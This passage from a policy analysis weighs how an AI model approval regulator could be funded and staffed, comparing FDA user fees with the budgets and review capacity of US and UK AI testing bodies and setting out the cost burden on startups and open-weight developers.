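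Congress added some protection by letting the FDA spend the fees only if public funding, both for the agency and for drug review, stays at or above its 1997 level after inflation. Fees therefore can't replace all the public money. In fiscal 2025 the minimum for drug review was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. Carpenter and colleagues' 2003 finding is also somewhat reassuring, but it concerns speed and can't show whether dependence on fees makes reviewers more lenient.

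An AI regulator would be in a weaker position than the FDA, which collected annual fees on 2,781 products in fiscal 2025, because it might get most of its money from five companies. If each paid an equal share, the agency would lose a fifth of that money if one company stopped releasing models or persuaded Congress to exempt it. Combining a compulsory levy with a reserve and a large share of public funding would reduce that risk.

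Private testing has a more direct form of the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still rest on tests by developers or by outside firms they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would at least make them less dependent on pleasing developers to get more work.

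### What the American and British testing bodies could handle

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable and GPT-5.6, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a budget of about $80 million for the UK's AI Security Institute.

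The American center has better access than its budget suggests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describe the center's agreements with five leading developers, which let it test models before release. ExecutiveGov reported that by May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. These versions let testers measure what a model can do if someone gets past its safeguards. The UK institute has also had early access to at least one leading American model, Fable, which it helped red-team before release.

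The next table estimates how many reviews each body could do in a year. It assumes that a staff-year costs $236,465, as at the FDA, that the whole budget goes to staff, and that half the staff test models. It also assumes that a narrow review takes ten people one month, which is a guess, and that an FDA-sized review takes 3.8 staff-years.

| | American center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
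| Staff-years it could buy | 42 | 340 |
| Staff-years for testing models | 21 | 170 |
| Narrow reviews a year | 25 | 200 |
| FDA-sized reviews a year | 6 | 45 |

These are probably upper limits, because the budgets must also pay for computing and offices. But the American figure for narrow reviews is realistic. The center has done about 40 evaluations since its first agreements in 2024, or roughly 20 a year.

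Anthropic and OpenAI together released flagship models at a rate of about 19 a year in 2026, so the center could barely manage a narrow review of each model. It would struggle when several arrived at once, as they did in early September. Four narrow reviews would need 40 people for a month, and on these assumptions the center has 21 testers. To meet a 30-day limit, an agency has to staff for its busiest month, which leaves some of its people with less to do in other months.

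The center has other duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary standards, assessments of foreign models and opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and describes the center as the industry's main contact in the government. These duties may make it awkward for the center to block an American company's model.

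The center's leadership has been less stable than the FDA's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has since filled in. The center also stopped publishing its reports on models, and in August Congress began asking why. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Supporters think closer ties to the White House could bring the center more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings. A bill that a House committee advanced in June would establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).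 The bill would make the center harder to abolish but would not by itself protect its findings from political pressure.

A full approval agency would be far larger. If each model took as many hours to review as a new application does at the FDA, 19 models a year would take about 72 staff-years. If those reviews were 8% of the agency's work, as new applications are at the FDA, the agency would need about 930 staff-years in total. At $341,000 per staff-year, that is about $320 million a year, or $17 million per model. This estimate is probably too high, because the FDA also oversees thousands of older products, and few AI models stay in use as long. But it suggests that a serious agency would need many times the American center's present budget.

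### Which firms could afford it

Many small companies don't have to pay the FDA's fees. A small business pays nothing for its first application, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt. A company that paid for an application and had it rejected can resubmit it without paying again. In fiscal 2025 the FDA collected the equivalent of 68 full application fees and waived or excused about 51. It aims to raise 20% of its fee revenue from applications and 80% from the annual charge on approved products, so companies that already have drugs on sale pay most of the fees.

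RAPS reported that Makary wanted to go further and lower the fees, which he called a barrier to small companies, individual inventors and academics. But Sertkaya and colleagues estimated the cash cost of one successful drug at $173 million, and even a full fee is less than 3% of that. The expensive part is producing the evidence, which a fee waiver doesn't pay for.

Approval would probably also take a larger share of revenue from smaller AI developers. Suppose that getting each model approved costs $10 million in fees, testing and paperwork. A developer with $10 billion in revenue and six models a year would pay 0.6% of its revenue. One with $500 million and two models would pay 4%, and a startup with $20 million and one model would pay half its revenue.

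Waiting for approval would widen the gap between established laboratories and startups. An established laboratory can keep selling its previous model during a review, but a startup with its first model has nothing to sell. If the startup spends $5 million a month, a one-month review would cost it another $5 million, and a 23-month review, the high estimate, would cost it $115 million. Many startups would run out of money before a review that long ended.

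The FDA's rules can favor early entrants even when the agency applies them equally to everyone. The first good treatment for a serious disease easily qualifies for priority review. A second drug that is only as good generally doesn't, so its maker waits about four months longer for a decision. An AI regulator that gave faster reviews to models with new benefits would hold back startups, since a startup's first success may be to match the leaders. If the regulator instead based review speed on added danger, it would help those startups, because a model that can do no more than those already on sale adds less risk.

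Exempting small developers would reduce their burden, but a sharp revenue cutoff would penalize companies that grow just past it. If only developers with more than $500 million in revenue needed approval, the threshold in California's SB 53, a two-model company that grew from $499 million to $501 million would gain $2 million in sales and incur $20 million in compliance costs. Charges that rise gradually with revenue would avoid this. The tests themselves should depend on what a model can do, not on the size of its developer.

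Open-weight developers are the hardest to fit into such a system. They give their models away, so they may earn little even from widely used ones, yet they may face the strictest tests. A fee per model could lead some to stop publishing or to publish abroad. Foreign developers that never apply would pay nothing, although their models would still need testing. The American center assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after its release, at public expense.

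A regulator could fund reviews with an annual charge like the FDA's. Most of the money could come from companies that earn large sums by running models for customers, including open-weight models that others built, and some of it could go to testing models whose developers can't or won't pay. Academic groups could then publish a model without a large bill, though they would still have to wait for the result. But the regulator would depend even more on a few very large companies.
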